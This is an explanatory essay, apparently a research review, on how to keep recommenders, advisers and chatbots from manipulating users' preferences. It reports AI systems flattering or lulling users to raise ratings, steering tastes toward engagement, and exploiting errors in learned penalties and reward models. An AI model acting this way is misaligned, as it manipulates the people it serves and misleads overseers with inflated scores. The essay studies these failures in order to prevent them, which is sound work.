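None of the methods stopped the drift. Even random recommendations caused some, because users in this simulation come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more, because it keeps showing each user the same topics. The path-specific objective removed the reward for causing drift, but not the drift that accurate recommendations cause.

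The test was also easy in one respect, because the researchers had written the rules by which preferences change and could compute the counterfactual preferences directly. Someone working with real readers would have to estimate them. The test doesn't show whether the remaining drift would be harmful, since the researchers say they don't know what behaviour towards users' preferences would be desirable.

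### When side effects do the harm

Removing a control incentive makes an agent safe only if the agent's unintended effects on the person are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state stable if side effects are unlikely to damage it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when someone presses the right spots but stays shut when someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They add that the earlier designs they reinterpret also need stability, which nobody had previously acknowledged.

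They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people already cope with influences from many directions. This is less convincing for someone who gets most of her news from the recommender. They also note that stability could fail if the content a user finds most interesting, given her present views, happens to radicalize her. A recommender designed only to interest her would then radicalize her as reliably as one designed to do so. Nobody knows how to prove that a state is stable, although an example can show that it is unstable.

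The choice of which posts to make available also matters. Holtman notes that if they are all stupid and viral, users' opinions will change no matter how the recommender chooses among them.

A planner that holds the person's state fixed can also overlook harm that an ordinary planner would avoid. The flattering answer earns 7 and then, once the user sees through it, 2, for a total of 9, while informing her earns 10. The planner that holds her state fixed doesn't count her disappointment, so it expects flattery to earn 7 + 5 = 12 and flatters her. Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example has the same structure, and they list it among the cases where judging outcomes by a person's uninfluenced preferences still leads to undesirable influence.

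An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows a deeper difficulty. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it. An assistant that judges everything by his present preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he will then value each step at −10. Using his present preferences as the standard doesn't stop the assistant from changing him, because fulfilling his present ambition changes him.

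Frozen preferences can also hold a person back. If a therapy chatbot learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may keep encouraging those patterns after he would otherwise have begun to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Retraining the model periodically may not help, since a locked-in person may sincerely ask to stay that way.

A policy baseline relaxes the lock-in, because it lets the assumed person develop as she would have without the system. But the system gets no credit for helping her develop further, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. If a tutor's designer included reading ability in the delicate state, the tutor would plan lessons as if its help made no difference to how fast the pupil learned to read.

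### A combination that never occurs

Calculating the score raises a separate problem. The score depends on what would happen if the agent's action affected the rest of the world as usual but left the person as the default action would have. No experiment can create this situation, because the agent takes only one action in each trial. For effects beyond a single time step, Farquhar and colleagues cite a proof that experiments can't in general determine what would happen.

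Suppose the adviser's first answer goes into the user's notes. The notes improve her later work, which the objective should count, and rereading them affects her mood, which it shouldn't. An experimenter can give her the notes or withhold them, but can't make them affect her work without also affecting her mood. A designer can calculate the separate effects in a simulation, or by making further assumptions about how the parts of the world depend on one another. Either way, the designer has to draw the causal graph, decide which changes in her count as mood and which as knowledge, and find a way to observe both.

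Errors in this calculation don't automatically restore the incentive to change the person. As long as her assumed state doesn't depend on the agent's action, an agent that misjudges her may serve her badly, but its plan can't score higher in its own model by changing that state. The incentive can return when the model attributes the effects of that state to something else.

Armstrong and Gorman give the example of an algorithm in a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players and earns money when they buy weapons. If a new player loses to someone with an expensive, flashy weapon, she concludes that the weapon is the key to winning and buys it. The designers want the algorithm to predict purchases as if her ranking of the weapons hadn't changed but her knowledge of the game had grown as usual.

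This works if the choice is between a plain longsword and a flashy sword that is equally good. The player learns the same skills from either opponent, so only her ranking differs, and with the ranking held fixed the algorithm predicts that she will buy the cheaper sword. It fails if the flashy weapon is a mace, because a player who watches someone use a mace also starts to learn how to use one.

| Opponent's weapon | Player's ranking | Skill she picks up | What she buys |
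|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Both equally good | Sword | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace is better | Mace | Mace |
| Never observed | Both equally good | Mace | Unknown |

The algorithm's score for the mace depends on the last row, but the data contain no evidence about that row. The data fit both a model in which purchases follow the ranking and a model in which purchases follow the skill. The correction works if the algorithm uses the first model, but if it uses the second, holding the ranking fixed changes nothing and the algorithm keeps promoting the mace.

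More data might include a few players in the missing row, but they would be unusual people. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm would then base its treatment of everyone on her.

The adviser's model can make the same mistake. Lulling leaves the user uncritical and less well informed. If the two always occur together in the logs, the model may attribute her 9 to what she doesn't know rather than to her mood. Holding her mood fixed then doesn't remove the 9, so lulling again scores 4 + 9 = 13.

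Some of the researchers who developed the control-incentive test agreed in a reply that an agent may still influence something it has no control incentive over, particularly when that thing is statistically tied to the reward. They had added "instrumental" to the term partly to distinguish control as a means from control as a side effect. Armstrong thought the danger was greater than that, because such an agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating people on purpose.

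*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes control incentives from intention, which concerns the reasons for which an agent chose its policy. In the graph its designers drew, the mace-pushing algorithm has no control incentive over the player's ranking, but in practice it still chooses the opponent who will change that ranking, for reasons its model classifies as skill.

### The cost of cutting more paths

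A designer could avoid the ambiguity by treating more of the person as delicate, for instance her knowledge as well as her mood. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) went further and cut every path through the other party's decision, using two small games.

In the first, a player who is strong 90% of the time chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees this choice decides whether to attack. The player gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. An ordinary agent always defends, so that the opponent believes it is strong even when it is weak. This averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points. With the path through the opponent's decision cut, the agent considers only the 1 point for matching its action to its strength, so it learns to retreat when weak. If the opponent attacks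 whenever it retreats, the agent averages 2.8 points, so being honest loses it only 0.1 points.

In the second game, the agent sees a number, and another player guesses it from the agent's report. The agent can earn points only by influencing that guess, sometimes with an honest report and, in about a tenth of rounds, with a misleading one. When the path through the guess is cut, nothing the agent does affects its score, so it learns nothing. Sahbane and colleagues note that the method rules out teaching, persuasion and coordination as well as deception.

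The comparison method, a shield, checks each candidate policy for deception during training and keeps a safe policy if the check fails. The shield found the best honest policy in both games. But it tested every possible situation, which is feasible only in games this small, and it needed a formal definition of deception and a safe policy to start from.

An adviser's job is closer to the second game than the first, because an adviser is supposed to help by changing what the user believes. If the designer treats all her beliefs as delicate, the adviser gets no credit for informing her. The designer could treat only her mood as delicate, but would then have to separate the effects of her mood from those of her beliefs.

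### The model that the designer still needs

The fixed-state version requires the least from a human model. The model must represent the user's current state and predict how a person in that state would rate each answer, but not how answers change her. A policy baseline also requires a forecast of how she would change under the default policy. If the designer learns that forecast from logs of people whom earlier systems had already influenced, the designer also needs a model of that influence.

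Any of these models would also be useful to a manipulator. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for giving systems more detailed knowledge of individuals, but warns that a model of someone's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could be used to find the arguments and framings most likely to overcome her resistance. Even a model that treats her present state as fixed would predict which flattery she would like.

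As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an application of path-specific objectives to a language model or a deployed recommender. The closest recent work is the MONA paper, in which Farquhar and colleagues apply the same graphical test. A MONA agent could still gain from an answer that makes the user less wary before she rates it. A path-specific planner would not gain from this if its model could correctly predict how she would have judged the answer without that influence. MONA needs neither a causal graph nor a forecast of an uninfluenced person, which may be why researchers tried it, rather than path-specific objectives, on a language model.

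## Penalizing the preference changes a system causes

A planner that treats a person's state as fixed does not account for its effects on her. A designer can instead have the system predict how it will change her and penalize it for that change. Carroll and colleagues proposed this for recommenders in 2022. Their recommender trains in simulation with the same learned human model that predicts these changes.

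### Safe shifts

Nobody has a complete list of the preference changes a recommender should avoid, and deciding which changes are bad is a separate problem. Carroll and colleagues therefore choose a few ways preferences might change that they trust, which they call safe shifts, and penalize a recommender when the changes it causes depart from them. They accept that this will also penalize some harmless recommenders.

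The crudest safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. But people's tastes also change without a recommender, so Carroll and colleagues add what they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the changes a user would go through if she could see and weigh all the available content herself. No user can do that, so the researchers substitute the changes she would go through with a recommender that picks content at random and therefore doesn't steer her.

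Both baselines are hard to estimate from real logs, because earlier recommenders have already influenced the people in them. One network therefore infers a user's initial preferences from her later choices. Another uses that estimate to predict how her preferences would have developed under random recommendations. The method does not recover other parts of her initial state that affect how she changes, such as what she expected the site to show her.

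### The price of a shift

To measure a shift, Carroll and colleagues value the same items twice:

D = Σ (uₜᵀxₜ − ūₜᵀxₜ)

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, uₜ is her preferences at that point, and ūₜ is the preferences she would have had under the safe shift. D is large when she enjoys what she picks much more than she otherwise would have. With a single baseline and a penalty weight λ, the recommender's score is

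engagement − λD = (1 − λ) × (value by her actual preferences) + λ × (value by her safe preferences).

In the two-round adviser example, suppose the safe shift is the state the user would be in if the adviser informed her. The table also includes the flattering answer. She rates it 7, then sees through it and rates the next answer 2.

| First-round action | Her actual ratings | Ratings with her state as informing leaves it | Score | Score at λ = 1 |
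|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | 5 + 5 | 5 + 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Lull | 4 + 9 | 4 + 5 | 13 − 4λ | 9 |
| Flatter | 7 + 2 | 7 + 5 | 9 + 3λ | 12 |

Lulling scores lower than informing once λ exceeds 0.75. At λ = 1, the formula no longer includes her actual ratings, so lulling scores 9, as it did when the planner held her state fixed. The clarifying question keeps its full score of 11 at any λ.

Any weight below 1 protects her only from weak manipulation. If lulling raises her second rating by g points instead of 4, it scores 9 + (1 − λ)g, which beats informing when g is greater than 1/(1 − λ). This threshold is 5 points at λ = 0.8 and 10 points at λ = 0.9.

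Flattery shows a different problem because it leaves the user less satisfied than she would have been, so D is −3 and the penalty becomes a bonus. Flattery beats informing once λ exceeds 1/3, but preventing lulling requires λ above 0.75, so no single weight rules out both. Using the absolute value of D would fix this example, since flattery would then score 9 − 3λ. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace theirs.

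A designer could also limit preference changes instead of penalizing them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a budget for the total change a system may cause in someone's preferences and a cap on the change at each step. The cap prevents sudden shifts, and the budget keeps small changes from adding up to a large one. If preferences are represented as probabilities over choices, the paper suggests measuring change with standard distances between distributions, which are never negative. Under a limit, a larger gain for the system can't offset a forbidden change. But someone still has to estimate how much the system changed the person's preferences.

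### A simulation with known preferences

Carroll and colleagues needed to check their estimates against users' true preferences, so they tested the method on simulated users. Each item of content is a direction on a circle, and so is each user's taste. An item is worth 1 to a user if it points the same way as her taste and −1 if it points the opposite way. A user picks item x with a probability proportional to

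s(x) · e^(β uᵀx),

where s(x) is the share of the feed devoted to that kind of item and β is how reliably she picks what she likes. Users start with tastes around 130°. The simulation sets β to 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement from users whose tastes it has moved to 270°. It can move them because they expect future feeds to resemble the current one, and they adopt tastes that such feeds would satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences.

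The researchers used logs of 10,000 user histories, each 10 steps long, with 7,500 for training the human model and 2,500 for validation. The model's estimates of users' preferences were almost as good as those calculated exactly from the true rules for how preferences change, though its estimates of how a user's preferences would have changed under a different recommender were somewhat worse.

To test the penalty separately from the model's errors, Carroll and colleagues first trained recommenders directly on the simulated users and scored them with the users' true preferences. They gave equal weight to the items' value under users' actual preferences, initial preferences and preferences under random recommendations, which is equivalent to a weight of 1/3 on each of the two shifts in the original penalty.

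| Recommender | Value by actual preferences (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender drove users' tastes into one small region of the circle, away from where they would have drifted under random recommendations. The −1.09 means that, with the tastes they would otherwise have had, these users would on balance have disliked what they picked.

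The penalty cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues call it a slight expense. The combined score rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but this comparison favours the penalized recommender because it was trained on that score, while the other was trained only on engagement. The result shows that training can reduce these preference shifts, but it doesn't show that reducing them makes users better off.

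A long horizon lowered the combined score without the penalty but raised it with the penalty. MONA prevents multi-step influence by shortening the horizon, whereas a penalized recommender needs a long horizon to predict which feeds will change its users later.

The last row also shows the sign problem from the flattery example. The items were worth 6.21 by users' initial preferences but only 5.28 by the preferences they actually had. D, measured from the initial preferences, was therefore negative, so the recommender earned a bonus for serving tastes its users had partly lost.

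### Training inside the learned model

A real developer can't look up users' preferences and would not want to test half-trained recommenders on users. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the training with the learned human model in place of the users. The model simulated the users' choices and supplied the estimates for computing the penalty.

The penalized recommender did nearly as well as before, with a true combined score of 15.52. The model estimated 15.15. It was much less accurate about the recommender that had trained without a penalty:

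| Unpenalized recommender, trained in the model | Model's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Value by actual preferences | 6.49 | 6.40 |
| Value by initial preferences | −0.80 | −1.24 |
| Value by preferences under random recommendations | 1.48 | −1.83 |
| Combined score | 7.17 | 3.36 |

The model correctly ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one, so a designer using it to choose between them would have picked the better one. But it gave the unpenalized recommender more than twice its true score, and nearly all of the error was in the random-recommendation row. Relative to that baseline, the true shift D was 6.40 + 1.83 = 8.23, while the model's estimate was 6.49 − 1.48 = 5.01. The model therefore underestimated the shift by about 40% for the recommender that most needed a penalty.

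Its estimate of engagement, however, was almost exact. Of these quantities, a company could check only engagement against observed data, so a comparison with real clicks would not have revealed a problem.

The logs were also unusually helpful. Half came from a recommender that showed an even mix of content 80% of the time, which is close to the random recommender used as the baseline. The other half came from a recommender that chose at random among feeds, each concentrated on one kind of content. Commercial logs come mostly from recommenders designed to increase engagement, and would probably contain less evidence about how people change without a recommender. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs will cover a wide enough variety of recommenders to make up for this.

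### Searching the penalty for mistakes

Penalizing preference changes still leaves the human model in the optimization. The recommender learns by choosing actions based on the responses the model predicts, and the model also determines the size of the penalty. The recommender can therefore raise its score by changing people less, or by changing them in ways the model doesn't detect.

Suppose the adviser can lull its user with many different wordings, each of which should get a penalty of 4 and a score of 9 at λ = 1. The model estimates the penalty correctly on average, but can be off by up to 2 points in either direction for any particular wording. Some wordings will then get a penalty of only 2 and score 11, which is higher than the 10 for informing the user. A search for the highest score will find those wordings because the model underestimates their penalties. The more wordings the adviser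 can try, the larger the error it is likely to find, even if the model is no less accurate on average.

In the experiment by Carroll and colleagues, the model didn't overrate the penalized recommender, so there is no sign that the recommender exploited errors in the penalty. But the recommender chose among only six kinds of feed and trained for less than half an hour on a laptop, so the result is weak evidence of what a stronger optimizer would find.

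*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) calls this kind of exploitation a well-known failure of reinforcement learning inside learned simulators. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language-model chatbot talked with a simulated user, and a learned reward model scored each reply. The scores kept rising during training, but performance on a separate benchmark, MindEval, rose at first and then fell. The chatbot had learned habits that the reward model overrated, such as stacking several questions in one reply. The researchers' method penalizes such patterns as they emerge, and they report that it also helps in long conversations. The method needs something like MindEval to show that performance has fallen, and a recommender's designer has no such outside measure of users' preferences.

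A designer can lower the risk by keeping a new recommender close to the ones that produced the logs. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) argues that a user model's predictions are probably more reliable for such recommenders. It also considers overestimates less of a problem than underestimates in the long run, because an overrated recommender goes on to a live test, which reveals its true value. This works for clicks, but if the overestimate concerns preference change, the live test exposes real people to the change, and the clicks may still look excellent.

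The simulated histories also lasted 10 steps, while people use a recommender for years. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of recommender agents, warns that when a simulated user and a recommender keep reacting to each other, small mistakes in predicted responses can compound and lead to wrong conclusions about long-term welfare.

Either of two proposed changes to the simulator would make the penalty harder to evade. *Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* proposes training the simulator through a contest in which one player searches for the policy whose real value differs most from its simulated value, and the other improves the simulator to close that gap. Researchers can measure the gap for robots or games, but measuring it for people would require evidence of how they respond to whatever the model gets most wrong, which could include the most manipulative policies. *LOGIGEN*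 suggests building simulated users from several different language models, so that an agent would have to find mistakes the models share.

### What a choice reveals

The method depends on the assumed rule that links preferences to choices. Carroll and colleagues think that without this or some other assumption, it would be too hard to infer preferences and learn how they change. Existing algorithms can learn both at once, but only if preferences change linearly and the designer knows how many variables make up a user's internal state.

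With the wrong rule, the model can mistake a change in layout for a change in preferences. Suppose people often click on whatever is at the top of the page, and the rule doesn't account for this. If a new recommender puts cooking videos at the top, the model will infer that users have come to like cooking. The recommender would then be penalized for a shift that never happened, while a real shift might go unnoticed if the layout hid it.

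Carroll and colleagues tested a mild version of this mistake by giving the model the wrong values of β. Its estimates remained close to the best possible ones, but larger errors in β made them worse. A wrong rule also predicted choices less well, so a designer could compare several rules and keep the one that best predicts real clicks. This comparison can't always identify the right rule, because different preferences can lead to the same choices. A designer could instead define the penalty on behaviour alone, but could then no longer distinguish what people do from what they want.

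Real people may not have preferences of the kind the model is meant to infer. In the model, a preference is whatever explains a choice at that moment, and Carroll and colleagues say this captures long-term preferences poorly. They also expect real changes in preferences to depend on people's beliefs about the world, which would take much more data to learn.

### Penalties that reward interference

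Penalizing change can give a system a reason to prevent change. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem with objects, using agents that lose points when the world departs from a baseline. In one grid world, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because the world would change irreversibly if the customer ate it.

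Initial preferences are the same kind of baseline. If a friend gets a user interested in opera, a recommender has trouble finding items that suit both her old and new tastes. It could score higher by shifting her back to her old tastes. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences static, which is one reason they combine this baseline with natural shifts. The friend would also have talked to her about opera under the random recommender, so the natural-shifts baseline gives the recommender no incentive to interfere.

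But comparing the world with what would have happened without the agent causes another problem. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline and is penalized. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a recommender that had helped someone discover a lasting interest in chemistry would be penalized for as long as she kept that interest, and could reduce the penalty by steering her away from chemistry.

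Krakovna and colleagues address this by comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on only its latest step. The agent is then penalized once for each change, and undoing the change later doesn't cancel the penalty. The agent must also forecast the delayed effects of each step, or it could put a vase on the belt without penalty. Applied to preferences, this baseline would remove the incentive to reverse good changes, but also any incentive to repair bad ones.

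Carroll and colleagues reassessed such baselines in 2024 and found that scoring by natural preferences can still reward unwanted influence. One example is Derek, the reluctant poet, whose ambition would have lasted if his assistant had left him alone. They also considered an outright ban on influence, under which the system may maximize a person's ratings only if her preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. In most of their examples, the only policy this allowed was to do nothing.

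### Later tests

More recent experiments have penalized effects that are easier to define than preference change. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) pair a module that maximizes engagement with one that discourages excessive sessions. They tested the combined system on simulated users who differed in traits such as impulsivity, with 200 runs for each type of user. It reduced addiction-like behaviour without losing engagement, compared with a recommender that only maximized engagement. A site can observe session length, so the penalty itself doesn't require inferring preferences, but it covers only a harm that the designer has already specified.

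Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, penalized a language model for its effect on a listener's beliefs. The model plays a seller who wants a buyer to come and see a house. Another language model plays the buyer, and the researchers query a model for the buyer's beliefs about features such as the size of the house. They compare two measures:

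- **Belief change** adds up how far the buyer's beliefs move, in any direction.
- **Belief misalignment** is how much further from the truth her beliefs are at the end than at the start.

Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that the house has a garage, and it has none. Her belief moves by 0.5 whether the seller tells the truth or lies, but the truth reduces her error by 0.5 and the lie increases it by 0.5. A penalty on belief change would treat the two answers alike and teach the seller to say as little as possible, while a penalty on misalignment would apply only to the lie. Misalignment also correlated better with the judgements of 20 human annotators (0.79) than belief change did (0.74).

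Abdulhai and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to keep misalignment low over whole conversations. Its average misalignment was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. They report no significant sacrifice in performance, though its reward for the seller's task was about a quarter lower (0.40 compared with 0.53), with wide variation between conversations. A simpler method, training the model to imitate a filtered set of conversations, reached a misalignment of 0.25 with a task reward of 0.52.

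In these tests, language models simulated the buyer and estimated her beliefs, so the seller was again training against a model of a listener. A seller could lower its measured misalignment by learning what that model fails to detect. Abdulhai and colleagues report no test of the trained seller on human buyers.

Their measure also depends on knowing the facts about the house. An adviser's designer could use it to penalize false beliefs about anything the designer can check, but a user's mood or taste for opera has no correct answer to compare it with.

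## Telling legitimate influence from manipulation

To penalize harmful changes in taste or mood without blocking good ones, a designer has to tell them apart, which can't be done from the ratings. Suppose the two-round adviser is a music service. In round one, it can play its user something she already likes, which she rates 5, or a difficult piece with an explanation of what to listen for, which she rates 4. If it chooses the difficult piece, she enjoys music more afterward and rates round two 9 instead of 5.

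These are the same ratings that informing and lulling earned, and most of the designs treat the lesson as they treated lulling. A planner that holds her state fixed scores the lesson at 4 + 5 = 9, below the 10 for playing it safe. A penalty at full weight also gives 9. If the lesson raises all her ratings equally, decoupled approval cancels the increase. MONA can treat the lesson differently because its overseer knows that this is a music lesson and can approve of it, but the overseer then has to decide for herself what counts as manipulation.

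Philosophers have proposed several criteria, which Robert Noggle reviews in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026. Four cases help to test them:

- A maths teacher orders the exercises so that a pupil comes to like the subject.
- A therapist leads a client to doubt a habit of thought.
- A doctor shows a smoker photographs of diseased lungs.
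- A man who doesn't want his friend to fly tells her, truthfully, about recent plane crashes.

Most people would probably call only the man with the plane crashes manipulative.

### Hidden influence

In an influential 2019 account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition covers the plane crash example, since the friend doesn't know why she is hearing about the crashes, and excludes the doctor, whose purpose is obvious. But it could also cover legitimate teaching and therapy, since a pupil may not know that the order of the exercises is changing her attitude, and a client may not recognize a therapist's techniques.

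The definition also leaves out tactics that people notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention must be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the aim.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* treats covertness as a likely requirement for manipulation. It argues that people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. Neither category fits a parent who gives in to nagging without being forced.

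Covertness is also hard to measure. Few people understand how a recommender works, so nearly all its influence is hidden to some degree. Asking users whether the recommender changed them may prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but warns that relying on it can backfire.

### Influence that bypasses reason

Another proposal is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. If bypassing means avoiding her reasoning altogether, the proposal covers hypnosis and an idealized kind of subliminal advertising, but not what the man with the plane crashes does, because his friend reasons from what he tells her. The proposal covers too much if bypassing means influencing her by anything other than facts and arguments. It would then include dressing up to make an impression at a job interview, and perhaps the doctor's photographs,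 which may tell the smoker nothing new.

On a more promising version, a manipulator induces a faulty state of mind. A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it goes mainly to something that matters little. The smoker's fear suits the danger, but the friend's fear of flying doesn't, even though everything she has heard is true. This account matches the usual judgement in all four cases, provided the teacher and therapist are leading people toward attitudes that make sense.

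The account requires someone to decide how much fear a flight deserves. It also has trouble with pressure. A patient may take a drug because her doctor will be upset if she refuses, without believing anything false. Noggle's own theory treats giving in to such pressure as a mistake too, because the person acts against her better judgement, but it is unclear whether all pressure works this way.

Choosing how to present information is difficult even when nobody intends to mislead. Patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% death rate, and a surgeon has to mention one figure first. Some defenders of such "nudges" argue that deliberate framing isn't manipulative, because some framing is unavoidable. A recommender's developer could say the same about the order of a feed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters that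 passengers on a crowded subway train inevitably bump into each other, but this doesn't excuse a job applicant who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for the interview.

### Intent and incentive

The teacher, therapist, doctor and worried man all intend to change someone, so that intention can't be what makes influence manipulative. On some accounts, manipulation requires an intention to lead the person astray. The philosopher Marcia Baron sets a weaker condition, that the manipulator wants someone to do something and is reckless about how to bring it about.

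Michael Klenk's 2022 account is similar and easier to apply to machines. He holds that manipulators influence people while disregarding whether their method reveals reasons to act, think or feel as the manipulators want. An adviser trained only on ratings seems to fit this description, because its objective doesn't include whether a rating came from good reasons. A music service trained the same way also seems to fit, even when it happens to teach its user something. Klenk's criterion therefore gives a designer grounds to change what the system optimizes, but doesn't identify which of the system's effects to penalize.

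Incentives are easier to check than intentions if the designer has a causal graph. But a control incentive doesn't imply manipulation. A system trained to order maths exercises has an incentive to change pupils' beliefs, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that the system would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, since a language model can learn manipulative language by imitating novels and websites.

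The same paper discusses tests for intent. Under one legal-style definition, a system intends a result if it has other options, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Checking foresight requires access to the system's model of the world, which may be hard to find in a language model. Another test changes how people respond and checks whether the system adapts. If lulling stopped working on simulated users, an adviser that lulled them to get better ratings would learn to stop. But a music service would also stop giving lessons to people who couldn't learn from them, so the test can't distinguish lulling from teaching.

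### Harm

A harm criterion would clear the teacher, therapist and doctor if the people they influence end up better off, but it would also clear some manipulation. By a common definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. If the friend's plane would have crashed, the man saved her life with the same tactic, so by this definition he didn't harm her. Some manipulation is also meant to benefit people. For example, making donation the default on organ-donor forms can greatly increase registrations, largely because people don't bother to opt out.

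The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to return. Someone who manipulates her into staying away helps her carry out her own decision, but helping her honestly would have been better. Harm makes manipulation worse, but it doesn't seem to be the only thing wrong with it.

For a recommender, a harm criterion also needs a baseline. The designer could compare the recommender's users with people who saw a random feed, a chronological feed or a competitor's feed, or who used no platform. If users would have become more polarized without the recommender, someone has to decide whether keeping them moderate is a benefit or an intrusion. The designer could avoid that decision by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but this would also prohibit the maths tutor.

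### Endorsement before and after

A system could also ask people what influence they want. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests that a social media company could ask users how much time they would like to spend on its site next month, and have its recommender take the answer into account. The company could also ask users afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Users' answers would then distinguish legitimate influence from manipulation, but their answers before and after may conflict.

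Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow. Suppose the assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content and eating unhealthily. She endorses the assistant's influence, although it would have horrified her at the start.

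Approval afterwards can therefore result from the influence being judged. But requiring approval in advance, with or without approval afterwards, would stop a teacher from winning over a pupil who hates maths, or a therapist from challenging a habit that a client wants to keep.

### A decision process with changing rewards

Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of this conflict, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process has states s, actions a, a rule for how actions change the state and a single reward function. A DR-MDP adds a set of human states θ, each with its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′). An action can change both the world and the person, according to the probabilities

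T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

A person in any state can rate any action, including one the system takes when she is in a different state. The model can therefore represent what Bob, before he believes in conspiracy theories, thinks of a system showing them to him once he enjoys them.

The researchers pair Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want this when she is tired, but once she has energy, she wants the nudges, even for times when she will be tired again. Her ratings are the same as Bob's:

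| Person giving the rating | System does nothing | System shows conspiracies or nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he naturally is, or Diana when tired | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist, or Diana when energized | −100 | 100 |

If the system acts, the person ends up in the state in the bottom row. If it does nothing, the person ends up in the top row. Over three steps, acting every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 from the ratings Bob or Diana gives at each step, and doing nothing earns 30. If natural Bob rated all three steps, acting would earn −300 and doing nothing 30. If conspiracist Bob rated them all, acting would earn 300 and doing nothing −300. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

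Someone might think the system should leave Bob alone but the trainer should nudge Diana. No rule based only on the numbers can give both answers, because the numbers are identical in the two cases. A rule based on endorsement can't either, because both people object beforehand and approve afterwards.

One reply is that nudging Diana is also wrong, because it is paternalistic. The researchers leave that question open. Another reply is that the model omits relevant facts, such as whether the theories Bob comes to believe are true. They accept that more information could distinguish the cases, but doubt that a designer could collect everything relevant in a system with many ways to influence people. Still, evidence about whether a belief is true, or how a person came to hold it, might help distinguish legitimate influence from manipulation where ratings can't.

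To keep the system from turning him into a conspiracy theorist, natural Bob would have to give that change a lower rating for every extra step the system planned ahead. This weakens another possible defense of adding up ratings, that he would have rated the change much lower than −100 if it were really so bad. If natural Bob may lower his ratings to get his way, conspiracist Bob may also raise his in response, and neither has a reason to stop. Adding the ratings also assumes that the two Bobs use the same scale, which philosophers dispute.

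### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose ratings count. The table shows what each objective recommends in the cases of natural Bob, tired Diana, and Derek, who wants to be a poet but would hate being one.

| Objective | Ratings that count | Show Bob conspiracies? | Nudge Diana? | Push Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each rating as the person gives it | Yes | Yes | No |
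| Final reward | Those of the person as she ends up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Initial reward | Those of the person as she starts | No | No | Yes |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those of the person as she would have become without the system | No | No | Yes |
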